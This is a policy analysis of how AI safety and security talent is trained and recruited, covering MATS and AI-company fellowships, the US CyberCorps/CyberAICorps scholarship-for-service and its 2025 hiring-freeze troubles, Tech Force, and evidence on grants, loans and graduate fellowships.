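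In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Better research or technical skills received 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a reference from a mentor 21. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true only if the last three are added together. Skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger CV may only help one applicant beat another. But where employers leave posts empty because they don't trust unknown juniors, a good reference could get one filled.

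Only 123 alumni replied to the survey, perhaps a quarter of the total, and successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also cites a 2024 MATS report as pointing to a significant counterfactual effect. Reports from fellows and mentors are some evidence, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. A new MATS programme for experienced researchers asks applicants what they would do if they didn't get a place. Those answers would be more useful if MATS later checked what the rejected applicants did.

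MATS could learn more about its effect by following the 63 people on its waiting list alongside the 126 who received offers. The comparison would somewhat overstate the programme's effect, because mentors preferred the people who got offers, but it would be much better than no comparison. MATS could make it fairer still by picking 60 applicants per cohort whom mentors find hard to separate and filling 30 places from among them by lottery. The programme would lose little by doing this, because applications predict performance so poorly.

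MATS would need about 290 people in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one. At three cohorts a year, the lottery would have to run for a little over three years. Many of the applicants who lost would join another fellowship, so the result would measure how much more MATS achieves than the alternatives, not what fellowships achieve as a whole. That comparison is more useful to a donor choosing between programmes.

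### Security specialists and senior professionals

Very few fellowships train the security specialists and senior people whom employers struggle to find. In MATS's summer 2026 cohort, the track closest to AI security was probably computing infrastructure. Of the 277 applicants who expressed an interest in it, six received an offer, and some of those six may have joined other tracks. MATS has since added a systems security track, and Anthropic runs a security fellowship alongside its safety one.

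A few months' training may be better suited to security than to most safety research. An experienced security engineer already knows how attackers get into a network, and mainly has to learn what is different about protecting model weights. But a stipend of $6,400 a month would be a large pay cut for many of these engineers.

Pay is also an obstacle for senior people in general. In August 2026, MATS (2026) announced a residency for experienced researchers that pays $155,000 to $285,000, presumably per year, and sets no fixed limit on computing. It lasts 6 to 24 months and will take up to 30 people a year, starting in early 2027. One track is for professors, policy researchers and senior industry researchers who want to move into AI safety. Another offers engineers and others a two-year research post as an alternative to a doctorate, and a third supports people founding an organisation or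 a new line of research.

Thirty residents a year is a lot compared with the roughly 100 mentors in a MATS cohort. But MATS offers residents the freedom to pursue their own research, and its announcement includes no requirement to supervise anyone. If most of them never take on juniors, the residency will produce good research but do little to ease the shortage of supervisors. Requiring residents to mentor one or two fellows in the second half of the residency would help, though it might put off some of the best applicants.

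MATS has also begun to train people who don't want to be researchers. Its autumn cohort added a track for founders and field-builders, as well as one on biosecurity. Several charities, including Successif and High Impact Professionals, advise people considering a career change, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds nothing that recruits senior professionals on the scale that student groups recruit young people. Most of these efforts are too new to have results.

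### Training paid for by AI companies

Some people object that fellowships run by AI companies mainly supply staff to firms that are also making AI more powerful. Anthropic tells applicants that they may be a good fit if they are interested in working there full-time, and more than 40% of the fellows in its early cohorts received an offer. Once hired, a safety researcher can move to another team. Even those who stay in safety may speed up AI development, since a model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell.

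Anthropic's newer fellowships strengthen the objection. In January 2026 the company advertised its fellowship as a way to speed up safety research. By September it also offered places in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers, and in making AI systems run faster, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Both kinds of work can make models more capable.

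In October, Anthropic opened two more fellowships, for scientists and for scholars in fields such as philosophy and law, to help its model Claude reason better about hard problems. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that datasets from an earlier group of science fellows now inform Claude's training. The new fellows will earn $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, compared with about $65,000 for a safety fellow. The higher pay doesn't prove that Anthropic values this work more, because the new fellows are more senior and most will have a doctorate. A count of "Anthropic fellows" may now include people who aren't training in safety.

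OpenAI's fellowship drew suspicion for a different reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the company announced it hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its internal safety teams. The timing is weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the report, because a programme with mentors and office space takes more than a few hours to arrange. A more serious worry is that outside fellows without access to internal systems can't replace staff who had that access.

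Defenders of company fellowships can reply that the most advanced models are inside these companies, so somebody has to make them safe there. Anthropic's safety fellows mostly use public tools and aim to publish, so other people benefit from their work. The company also says it has helped many fellows into safety jobs elsewhere. A good engineer who would otherwise have joined a product team at an AI company does less to advance capabilities by joining its safety team. The objection to company fellowships is stronger for someone who would otherwise have stayed at a university or gone to a government institute.

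The public data can't show which kind of fellow is more common. MATS counts more than 200 alumni at employers that include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Britain's AI Security Institute and several charities. In its alumni survey, MATS classes 94% of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so the categories must overlap. Neither source shows how many alumni at AI companies work on safety, or how many have since moved to other teams.

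The objection also applies to fellowships that charities pay for. Many MATS mentors work at AI companies, and the new residency is open to alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", which suggests that MATS regards a job at one as a normal next step. Donors are therefore paying to train some of the future staff of very rich employers. That may be money well spent if the fellows do safety work that the companies would otherwise neglect. To get evidence of this, donors could make grants conditional on fellowships reporting how many alumni work at AI companies, and on which teams, one, three and five years after they finish.

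## Scholarships repaid in government service, and direct government hiring

People who finish a fellowship can work wherever they like, and many go to AI companies. Under a scholarship for service, the government pays for a degree and the student works for the government for a few years afterwards. If the student doesn't do the work, the scholarship becomes a debt. The United States has run such a programme for cybersecurity, CyberCorps, since 2001 and extended it to AI in 2026. For most of the programme's history, nearly all its graduates found qualifying jobs, but many couldn't when the government froze hiring in 2025.

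### What the student and the government agree to

CyberCorps grew out of a 1998 presidential directive, and its first 31 students started in autumn 2001. By October 2025, 6,146 people had received a scholarship, according to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). NSF gives grants to universities, which choose the students. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) approves the jobs students take afterwards.

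A scholarship pays tuition and a living stipend for up to three years. In return, the student does summer internships and then works in government cybersecurity for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. The work must start within 18 months of graduation and finish within five years. At least 70% of scholars must go to the federal executive branch. Up to 20% can go to other public bodies, such as state governments and federally funded research centres, and up to 10% can teach at participating universities. Agencies can hire the graduates without an open competition, which removes one of the slower steps in federal recruitment.

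Suppose a student receives $75,000 a year for a two-year master's degree. If she leaves her agency job after one year, half the scholarship becomes a loan, and she owes $75,000. If she never finds a qualifying job, she owes the full $150,000, with interest from the date of the award. The foundation can cancel the debt for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship, but it rarely does. Between 2018 and 2025 it released 18 students from all or part of their obligation.

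Only American citizens and permanent residents can apply, which excludes foreign students on temporary visas, who earn a large share of American science doctorates. Most of the jobs require a security clearance. The programme also produces few researchers. Only about 3.5% of its graduates since 2018 took a doctorate, while 55% took a master's degree and 40% a bachelor's.

The programme's budget was about $63 million in fiscal 2024 and $72 million in fiscal 2025. Between 970 and 1,318 students held a scholarship at some point in each year from 2018 to 2025, so the 2025 budget comes to roughly $55,000 to $74,000 per student. A four-month Anthropic fellowship costs about twice that.

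The scholarship helps agencies with fixed pay scales compete for recruits. Students who graduated between 2020 and 2025 earned $84,587 on average in their government jobs. Adding about $65,000 of scholarship for each year of service brings the total to around $150,000 a year, which is much closer to what a technology company might pay. This works only if the agency finds recruits two or three years in advance and has posts for them when they graduate.

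### From cybersecurity to AI

The foundation renamed the programme CyberAICorps in February 2026. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, defines "CyberAI" as the use of AI in cybersecurity together with the security and resilience of AI systems. Each university that applies for scholarship money has to choose one of two focus areas.

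| Focus area | What graduates learn to do | Minimum AI courses | Minimum cybersecurity courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Use AI to defend computer systems | 2 | 4 |
| AI | Protect AI systems and their infrastructure | 4 | 2 |

Only the AI focus area is mainly about AI security. Two cybersecurity courses are little preparation for protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service, though students also do internships and supervised research.

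NSF announced the first 14 awards on 28 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*. Most of the project titles in NSF's announcement suggest that students will learn to use AI as a tool, with terms such as "AI-augmented", "AI-enabled" and "AI-empowered". Only two, from the University of Central Florida and Vanderbilt University, clearly refer to securing AI itself. A title is weak evidence of what a course teaches, however, and NSF says the projects will cover both using AI and securing it.

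The programme hardly covers the wider field of AI safety. Before it was renamed, it paid for six new courses on AI and cybersecurity, including one on alignment and one on defending AI systems against manipulation. Florida State University trained students to attack AI models to find their weaknesses. These are useful, but in its call for proposals the programme does not ask universities to teach students how to test a model for dangerous abilities, control a model that works against its users or write AI policy.

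Graduates also rarely go to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the part of government that tests AI models. Commerce has employed 72 graduates in 25 years. The Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), has employed 1,970 of the 4,724 graduates with jobs on record.

The programme may help AI security more after graduates have finished their service, when they are free to join AI companies. Security specialists are among the people these companies most often advertise for. Some graduates also start companies. Dan Guido, who interned at the NSA as a CyberCorps student, went on to found the security firm Trail of Bits, which had 80 staff when the programme honoured him in 2021.

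The name change showed how hard it is to fit a three-year course to a subject that changes this quickly. In spring 2026 the two agencies emailed universities to say that students enrolling now wouldn't be employable in two or three years without a substantial background in AI. New students needed a plan for acquiring one, effective immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026).

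Students already on the programme learned from this that they belonged to its "legacy" version. CyberScoop's *Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI* reports that one student complained that nearly all their universities had been discouraging the use of AI. The foundation replied that students need the skills by graduation, not on entry. OPM added that the foundation had encouraged universities to spend professional development money on AI training. These answers are sensible for students with two years left, but not much help to those who were about to graduate.

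### How many graduates found jobs

The foundation's headline placement rate is 95.3%, or 4,724 graduates who found a qualifying job out of 4,959. That total excludes graduates who were still looking and had time left to find one. The programme had 5,341 graduates by October 2025, and about 88% of them had found a qualifying job.

| Who counts in the total | Placed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
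| Graduates, leaving out those still looking | 4,724 | 4,959 | 95.3% |
| All graduates | 4,724 | 5,341 | 88.4% |
| Everyone who has stopped studying, including those who left without a degree | 4,724 | 5,525 | 85.5% |

The 88% rate slightly understates how many graduates find work, because some who graduated in May and were still looking in October would soon have found jobs. The 95.3% rate is right only if they did as well as earlier graduates, which was no longer a safe assumption in October 2025.

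The foundation's table lists students by the year they started, and its rows don't add up to its printed totals. The rows give 4,056 graduates placed rather than 4,724, 4,365 rather than 4,959 in the total used for the headline rate, and 1,389 people still studying rather than 621. They also show 320 of the 391 students who started in 2022 still at university, although the scholarship lasts at most three years. The most likely explanation is that the rows are older than the totals, which would make the totals the better guide. The rates for individual years are unreliable either way.

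Most graduates who found work did so quickly. Of those who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025, 55% took up to three months and another 26% took four to six. Only 3% needed more than 18 months.

Many also stayed. In a survey of 440 people who had finished their service between one and eight years earlier, just over half had spent at least three years in their first position, the longest anyone could have owed. The survey counted moving to a different post at the same agency as leaving, so the share who stayed in government that long may be higher. But people who like their government careers are probably more willing to answer a government survey.

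Seventy-two per cent of supervisors said the programme's graduates were better employees than other graduates in similar posts, and 70% said the same of interns. This doesn't show that the programme made them better, because universities award the scholarships on merit and so probably pick good students. OPM also helps to run the programme it evaluated.

As with the fellowships, none of this shows what would have happened without the programme. Some students told CyberScoop that they had always wanted to work for the government, while others hadn't considered it until someone offered to pay for their degree (*Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*). The programme adds government staff only by recruiting the second group, unless it also persuades the first group to stay longer. Universities could learn more by comparing the students they narrowly accepted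 with those they narrowly rejected.

### When the government stopped hiring

President Trump froze federal hiring in January 2025. By January 2026, the federal workforce was 9.9% smaller than in September 2024, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. Departures explain only part of this decline. *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent* cites a Pew Research count of 116,912 people who joined the federal government in 2025, less than half as many as the year before.

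In February 2025, CyberCorps students began losing job offers from employers including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services. In August, universities learned that the programme had cancelled its job fair for the following January, where students normally meet employers in person. Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* describes students who spent several semesters as interns getting to know managers who might hire them, before those managers lost their jobs or took offers to leave.

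In July, OPM advised students to "get creative" and suggested state and local government, but they found few jobs there either. It also reminded them that working for a government contractor wouldn't count towards their service. Online job fairs replaced some of the cancelled events, and one student waited in a virtual queue for hours before hearing that the agency had no openings. More than 200 scholars organised to lobby for relief. One, from Indiana University, already had over $100,000 of debt from a first degree and now faced another $150,000.

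The foundation's figures show the backlog. In October 2025, 410 graduates were still looking for a job within their 18 months, nearly three times as many as earlier years would suggest. Earlier graduates took an average of roughly four and a half months to find a job, as estimated from the foundation's figures, and nearly 400 students a year started the programme between 2019 and 2023. If about as many graduated each year, around 150 would be looking at any time.

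Students on the Pentagon's parallel scholarship, the Cyber Service Academy, fared no better. The Pentagon pays over $100,000 a year for each student. In May 2025, senators warned the defence secretary that a hiring freeze could stop the programme's graduates from entering federal service. The NSA, the biggest employer of CyberCorps graduates, was already under a freeze that the Defense Department had ordered in February (*Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy*, 2025). Students can therefore be shut out by a hiring freeze even when their future employer pays for their degree.

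The government responded mainly by promising more time. In November 2025, OPM said it would work with the foundation on a "mass deferment" of the deadlines, and that no scholar had yet had to start repaying. According to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*, an organiser of the student group replied that a deferment would do little while the administration remained hostile to federal hiring. A deferment doesn't create jobs, but it does keep scholars' debts from falling due while they look for work.

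In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defence agency, offered CyberCorps students 100 internships, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). It cancelled them in April 2026 because Congress hadn't agreed on funding for its parent department. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reports that this was the second year of disruption in a row for some applicants. Congress restored the funding soon afterwards, but CISA didn't answer when reporters asked whether the internships were back on.

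As a partial substitute, 27 universities hosted 76 of their own scholars in the summer of 2025 for paid research supervised by professors. The research let students keep learning but didn't put them in contact with potential employers.

The programme was also at risk. The foundation paused new enrolment in autumn 2025 and resumed it in January 2026. The administration asked Congress for $21.7 million for fiscal 2026, a cut of 65%. Congress provided $63 million, although the executive branch had stopped hiring the people the programme trained. The administration requested $21.7 million again for 2027, and a congressional report recommended $60 million to $70 million. These figures come from CyberScoop's *CyberCorps is adapting to AI. The budget isn’t keeping up*, an opinion piece whose lead author, Mark Montgomery, worked on the law behind the programme.

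Federal recruitment has since picked up. In April 2026, OPM expected to place nearly all eligible scholars within a couple of months, though it gave no numbers. It has suspended the 70% target for federal jobs, which it admits it can't meet for now. CISA has advertised full-time posts for scholars graduating in 2026. In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and to make at least a third of their outside hires early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

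For people who graduated in May 2025, the original 18 months ended in November 2026. Those without a qualifying job by then depended on OPM to grant the deferment it had promised.

Trust may not return when the freeze ends. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, worked in Congress for one of the programme's main supporters, and doesn't know how the government can win it back. Professors who nominate students may hesitate to recommend a scholarship that could leave those students with six-figure debts. In November 2026, OPM's director and the transport secretary urged students at a Texas university to consider federal careers, but Newhouse's *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (2026) reports that young workers in general are losing interest in them.

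### How to share the risk

The main flaw in the design is that the government controls both the jobs and the penalty for not having one. If it freezes hiring, it saves on salaries, and the student owes it the cost of the degree. The student bears nearly all the risk and has no influence over it. In the earlier model of a research budget, the scholarship increases the number of people willing to do the work, but someone still has to fund the posts.

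The simplest fix would be to require repayment only from graduates who turn down a suitable job or leave one early, not from those who never receive an offer. The deadline would also pause automatically whenever the main employers freeze hiring. If all 410 graduates who were looking in October 2025 had debts of $150,000, cancelling those debts would cost about $62 million in lost repayments, a little less than a year's budget. The government has already spent that money and would otherwise recover it slowly from people at the start of their careers.

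A student could abuse this rule by applying half-heartedly, waiting out the 18 months and then joining a company. OPM could guard against that by requiring a minimum number of applications or by making the offers itself. The risk seems small, because only 170 of the 4,959 graduates the foundation counts have ended up in repayment.

Several students proposed awarding a scholarship only when a job exists for its holder. Agencies would have to commit posts two or three years ahead, which is difficult when Congress sets their budgets every year. The Pentagon's experience with its own scholarship suggests that these commitments would need legal protection from hiring freezes. The programme would also shrink whenever agencies were cautious about committing posts, but that is better than a larger programme that leaves graduates in debt because they have no government job.

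Letting graduates work for a wider range of employers would help too. MITRE, the Sandia, Idaho and Lincoln laboratories and two university research centres, all outside the civil service, have already employed 911 graduates, or 19% of those placed. For AI security and safety, eligible employers could include charities that test models for the government, such as METR, and contractors who do the same work as the agencies that hire them.

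A longer list of eligible employers protects students only if the added employers don't depend on the same budget. State governments had few openings in 2025 partly because their own funding was uncertain, and a contractor can lose its contracts in the same month that an agency loses its staff. Privately funded charities and companies therefore protect students better.

One objection to including companies is that taxpayers would be training staff for rich employers. The government could address this by letting a company repay the scholarship and release the graduate from the service obligation. $150,000 is a small sum for an AI company, and the government could use it to train someone else. Too many graduates might take this option in years when agencies want to hire, so it could be limited to those who have searched for government work for six months.

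A House bill introduced in January 2025 would extend these scholarships from three years to five, according to LegiPlex's *Dale Strong Authored & Sponsored Legislation*. That would suit doctoral students, whom AI safety research needs more than most government security work does. But five years is longer than a presidential term, so students' job prospects would depend on the hiring policy of an administration not yet elected when they enrolled. They would also owe up to five years of service, or a much larger debt. Without a fairer rule on repayment, the longer scholarship would be a worse deal for students than the present one.

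Randomised trials have separately tested whether students respond better to grants or to loans. Given the events of 2025, a grant that can turn into a loan through no fault of the student should be judged partly as a loan.

### Hiring people who already have the skills

Direct hiring avoids the long wait between paying for a degree and getting an employee. An agency that needs someone this year can check whether it has the money and an open position before it makes an offer. If it later withdraws the offer, the candidate loses the job but doesn't owe the government for a degree.

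The main American example is Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to recruit an initial group of about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. It hires software engineers, data scientists and product managers, and added cybersecurity specialists in April 2026. OPM said it would recruit CyberCorps participants for the cybersecurity posts, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*, so the programme could absorb some of the backlog.

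Even direct hiring is slow. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that about five months after the launch, Tech Force had made about 200 hires but only around 10 had started work. *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that OPM had reached 500 by 18 November 2026, half its initial goal. No new scholarship could have supplied 500 engineers that quickly, but they equal about 3% of the 16,500 people in IT posts whom the federal government had lost since the start of Trump's second term. Keeping a few hundred more of those people would have been quicker than setting up a scholarship or Tech Force.

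Short terms also limit what the government gets. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told a House committee that young people think about careers in small increments rather than 40-year stretches, and that stability isn't what attracts them. FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people’s approach to work* contrasts this with a Deloitte survey of more than 23,000 younger workers, in which stability was among the top three career goals.

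Kupor may be right about the engineers who apply, since people who most want stability are unlikely to choose a two-year job. But in the earlier model of supervision, a junior takes three years to become a mentor, so a recruit who leaves after two has taken some of a senior colleague's time without ever supervising anyone. Tech Force staff can stay on, and the programme's long-term value depends largely on how many do.

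Secondment can bring experienced people into government. Tech Force plans to borrow managers from companies, which would give them unpaid leave to work for the government, and its partners include OpenAI and xAI. Secondees know the industry and can supervise others immediately. The drawback for AI safety is the conflict of interest. If OpenAI lent someone to the office that tests OpenAI's models, that person would be examining the work of colleagues they expected to rejoin. Government could still use secondees from AI companies to secure its own systems, where the conflict is much smaller, and find its model testers elsewhere.

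The Pentagon opened a one-year cyber apprenticeship in July 2026 for people without conventional qualifications. It pays $22,584 a year, according to IT Brew's *Department of Defense internship program for cyber pros aims to correct balance*. The Pentagon closed applications early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). That many applications is evidence against a general lack of interest in government work. The Pentagon was short of more than 20,000 cyber staff in 2025, so it evidently had both vacancies and willing beginners, and needed a way to prepare the beginners for the jobs.

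### Staffing the government AI institutes

Government bodies that test and regulate AI mostly hire directly, and Britain's record is the most encouraging. Its AI Security Institute hired its roughly 250 staff in about two years. If Britain had instead started a scholarship in 2023, the first students on two-year courses would only just have been graduating by then. The institute shows that a government with money and posts can build a large organisation quickly, though most of the 250 weren't technical staff, and some may have come from other safety organisations.

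The EU's AI Office is a less encouraging case. The average pay of CyberCorps graduates falls well within its advertised salary range, but the American graduates also had their degrees paid for and promised to stay. The AI Office has no such arrangement with its recruits. An EU scholarship for service might suit the office quite well, since it can't easily raise its pay scale. The office would need to guarantee posts for the graduates, the first of whom would arrive around 2029.

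CAISI has too little money to hire many people. Its budget of about $15 million is roughly a fifth of what CyberCorps received in fiscal 2025. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing. CyberCorps takes in more than six times that many students every year.

The $17 million increase that NIST plans for CAISI would pay for at most 68 more people on the same assumption. Most of the first recruits would have to be experienced, because someone has to design the tests and check the results. CyberAICorps graduates could then fill some of the junior security posts from about 2028. Until CAISI has those posts, more scholarships would only increase the number of graduates competing for them.

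## Trials and comparisons of funding for degrees

CyberAICorps gives students a grant that turns into a debt if they don't do the promised work. A government could offer the same terms as a loan that it pays off for graduates who do the work. New York University's law school assigned students to one or the other by lottery, and those with grants were more likely to take the jobs the school wanted to support. Evidence on science students, which comes from weaker comparisons, suggests that a fellowship makes a modest difference to the person who wins it, although funding more places can still produce more scientists.

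### Grants and loans of equal value

*Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2009) studied people admitted to a law school, which assigned each of them one of two aid packages by lottery. Under one package, students borrowed their tuition, and the school repaid the loan if they worked in public interest law, which pays much less than corporate law. Under the other, the school paid the tuition, but students had to reimburse the school if they didn't work in public interest law.

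Suppose each package is worth $60,000. A graduate who goes into legal aid pays nothing under either package, and one who joins a corporate firm pays $60,000 under either, so someone who cared only about money would make the same choice whichever package they drew. But students with the grant were 36 to 45% more likely to go into public interest law. For example, if 30 out of 100 students with loans had done so, 41 to 44 out of 100 with grants would have. When the school announced the results of the draw before enrolment, people offered the grant were also twice as likely to enrol.

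Field's explanation is psychological. A student with the loan is in debt from the first term until the school finishes paying it off, though a corporate salary can clear the debt sooner. A student with the grant owes nothing unless they leave public interest work. In some years, part of the difference could also come from who enrolled, since a larger share of the students offered the grant accepted. The distinction doesn't matter to a funder who only wants more public interest lawyers.

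For scholarships tied to safety work, this favours the design of CyberAICorps over loan forgiveness, provided that graduates can find qualifying jobs. It may also explain some of the anger when federal hiring stopped, because students who had accepted a grant, perhaps to avoid borrowing, then faced a debt they could do little to prevent.

A scholarship tied to AI safety would have two further problems. Someone would have to decide which jobs count, which is harder than in law because an engineer who trains models to follow instructions may be doing safety work, product work or both. The debt may also be too small to influence the graduates whom companies want most, since someone who owes $150,000 and has an offer of $1 million a year can repay it.

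Since both of the law school's packages had conditions, the lottery can't show what a grant without conditions would do. Rothstein and Rouse's *Constrained After College* comes closer. It studies a highly selective university that replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants in the early 2000s. They found that debt led graduates to take substantially better-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest work. But the students who received grants also had more money overall, so this result could reflect an ordinary need for income. Rothstein and Rouse think that explanation is likelier, because young people often can't borrow enough to live comfortably on a low salary.

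If they are right, a charity could get some of the benefit without paying for anyone's degree. It could help a trained engineer with student debt take a safety job at a non-profit by covering the loan payments for as long as the engineer stays.

### What a fellowship changes for the winner

The National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship is the best-known American award for doctoral students in science. It lasts three years, and in 2021 it paid $34,000 a year to the student and $12,000 a year to the university, for a total of $138,000 over the three years. Reviewers pick roughly the best fifth of applicants, then divide them into winners and honourable mentions, who receive recognition but no money.

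*Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compared 1,836 winners with 1,842 people who received honourable mentions from 1995 to 2005. It matched the two groups by field, year, sex, type of university, earlier publications and other characteristics. The estimated effects below also adjust for differences between departments, so they can be smaller than the raw differences between the groups.

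| Outcome | Winners | Honourable mentions | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a doctorate | 87% | 82% | 2.5 points higher |
| First job was a postdoctoral post | 47% | 41% | 5.7 points higher |
| First job was in academic research | 54% | 48% | 4.3 points higher |
| First job was in research of any kind | 86% | 87% | None detected |
| First job was on the tenure track | 11% | 11% | None detected |

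The award also increased a winner's output by an estimated 0.029 papers when credit for each paper is divided among its authors, or about 11% of the average output of all the students in the study. Winners also received more citations and had more co-authors. However, the most prolific tenth of students published no more with the award than without it.

These effects are small for $138,000. If only 2.5 more students in every 100 finish a doctorate, each additional doctorate costs about $5.5 million, though that figure is misleading because students with honourable mentions had funding too. Graddy-Reed and colleagues assume that most of them held assistantships, in which the university pays a student to teach or to work on a professor's project. The comparison is therefore between two ways of paying for a doctorate, and it shows very little about people who can't get any funding.

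Even these small effects may be overestimates. Reviewers read references and personal statements that the researchers couldn't see, so the winners may have been slightly stronger candidates from the start. In an evaluation published in 2002, NSF warned about the same problem in earlier studies that compared winners with non-winners whom reviewers had placed in the same quality group.

A fellowship could do harm if it separated students from the professors who would otherwise train them. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016) found in *Training the Scientific Workforce* that biomedical students on assistantships were more likely to go into research careers than those on fellowships. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found no sign of isolation on average. The award they studied raised the chance that a student would publish with their supervisor by about four percentage points, possibly because professors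 who don't have to raise money for a student have more time to work with them.

Some winners had a worse experience. One told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that the department hadn't supported their proposal and that the award felt isolating. A student who brings AI safety funding to a department where nobody studies AI safety could easily have the same experience. Other winners said the money let them choose their own research directions. That freedom is probably the main attraction of a fellowship for someone who wants to study AI safety, since an assistantship usually means working on whatever the professor has a grant for.

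### Why total numbers can rise anyway

A fellowship can add a scientist even if it doesn't change the winner's career. Suppose a department has ten assistantships and ten doctoral students. One student wins a fellowship, and the department gives the vacant assistantship to an eleventh student. The winner would probably have finished anyway, so comparing winners with honourable mentions would show almost no effect, even though the department produces one more doctorate.

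When the American government funds one more doctoral student, universities seem to produce about one more doctorate. Education Research Report (2025) summarises the study that found this, which covered nearly all American science and engineering doctorates since 1950 and used changes over time in support from different government agencies. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found that when biomedical departments received more fellowships and traineeships from the National Institutes of Health, their total enrolment rose, especially among women. Each additional doctorate therefore probably costs about as much as training one student, which is far less than $5.5 million.

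Larger stipends also attract more applicants. The economist Richard Freeman and two colleagues examined half a century of applications for the NSF fellowship. They found that when the fellowship was worth more relative to other opportunities, more people applied and the winners had stronger academic records. This is good evidence that students respond to money, but some of the extra applicants would have started a doctorate anyway.

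Many additional doctorates would not produce an additional safety researcher. Suppose a government pays for 1,000 more doctorates in AI, and the new students choose topics in the same proportions as papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2026. About 83 would work on safety, and many of the others would make AI more capable. Suppose instead that a charity pays for 100 doctorates that must be about safety, and half of the students would have chosen the subject anyway. That would add 50 safety researchers with a tenth as many places. This result depends heavily on the figure of one half, which is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

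### The National Defense Education Act

Advocates of a large public programme of AI scholarships often cite the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which Congress passed the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The act funded low-interest student loans, graduate fellowships, tests to identify able pupils, and laboratory equipment and language teaching in schools. Borrowers who became public school teachers could have a tenth of their loan cancelled for each year they taught, up to half. This was an early version of the loan forgiveness that Field later tested.

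The number of scientists rose quickly after the act, but it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to it. Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005), in *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, reviewed four of its ten main provisions for the White House science office. They concluded that the four "contributed to general upward trends" and helped students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college. They didn't estimate how many scientists the country would have had without the act.

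Brookings' *Investing in the Best and Brightest* concludes more confidently that the fellowships of that period drew young people into science. But it credits the act's fellowships together with National Science Foundation fellowships and research spending, all of which increased at about the same time. The research money created jobs for the graduates. In the 1960s, the baby boomers also reached college age, and many young men could postpone military service by staying in education.

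The National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) covers what the fellows went on to do. But their careers, like those of AI safety fellowship alumni, don't show how many would have done as well without the award.

The fellowships were available only in new or expanding graduate programmes, and they gave preference to people who wanted to teach in universities. Congress was therefore trying to increase the number of people who could train scientists as well as the number of scientists. These conditions receive less attention than the spending, but they make the fellowships still a useful precedent. Modern proposals for AI scholarships mostly don't include measures to increase the number of teachers.

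### British scholarships and doctoral centres

Britain's newest scheme, the Spärck AI Scholarships, pays for a master's degree at one of nine universities. The UK Government has committed £17.2 million, and the first students started in October 2026. The University of Southampton's *Spärck AI Scholarship* covers full fees and provides a stipend of £20,780, while the stipend at University College London is £22,780.

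Foreign students can apply, though perhaps not on equal terms everywhere. Imperial College London's *Spärck AI Scholarships* describes an award that covers fees at the British student rate. Overseas students are usually charged much more, so they may have to pay the difference.

Published figures for the number of places conflict. University of Cambridge's *Cambridge and DSIT announce prestigious Spärck AI Scholarships* gives 100 scholars over four years, but FindAMasters' *Spärck AI Scholarship* lists up to 100 in 2026/27 alone. The larger number is more likely. A total of 100 over four years would mean 25 places a year across all nine universities, and Imperial and Southampton alone offered 19 for the first year (8 and 11 respectively). The budget also supports the larger number, since £17.2 million would pay for 400 scholars at £43,000 each.

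The scheme covers AI in general. O'Shea writes in *Imperial selected to deliver new government-backed Spärck AI Scholarships* that it responds to demand for AI skills and leadership in research, industry and the public sector. Scholars get help finding work placements, including some in government, so a few may spend time at a body such as the AI Security Institute. Reserving placements there could increase that number at very little cost.

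The scholarships probably won't add many people to AI, let alone to safety. Cambridge says scholars will come from the top 1% of AI talent worldwide, and several of the universities require applicants to have already applied for a course or received an offer. Most people who meet that standard could study somewhere without the scholarship. The scheme is more likely to influence which country they study in. The American evidence also suggests that funding has the least effect on the output of the strongest students.

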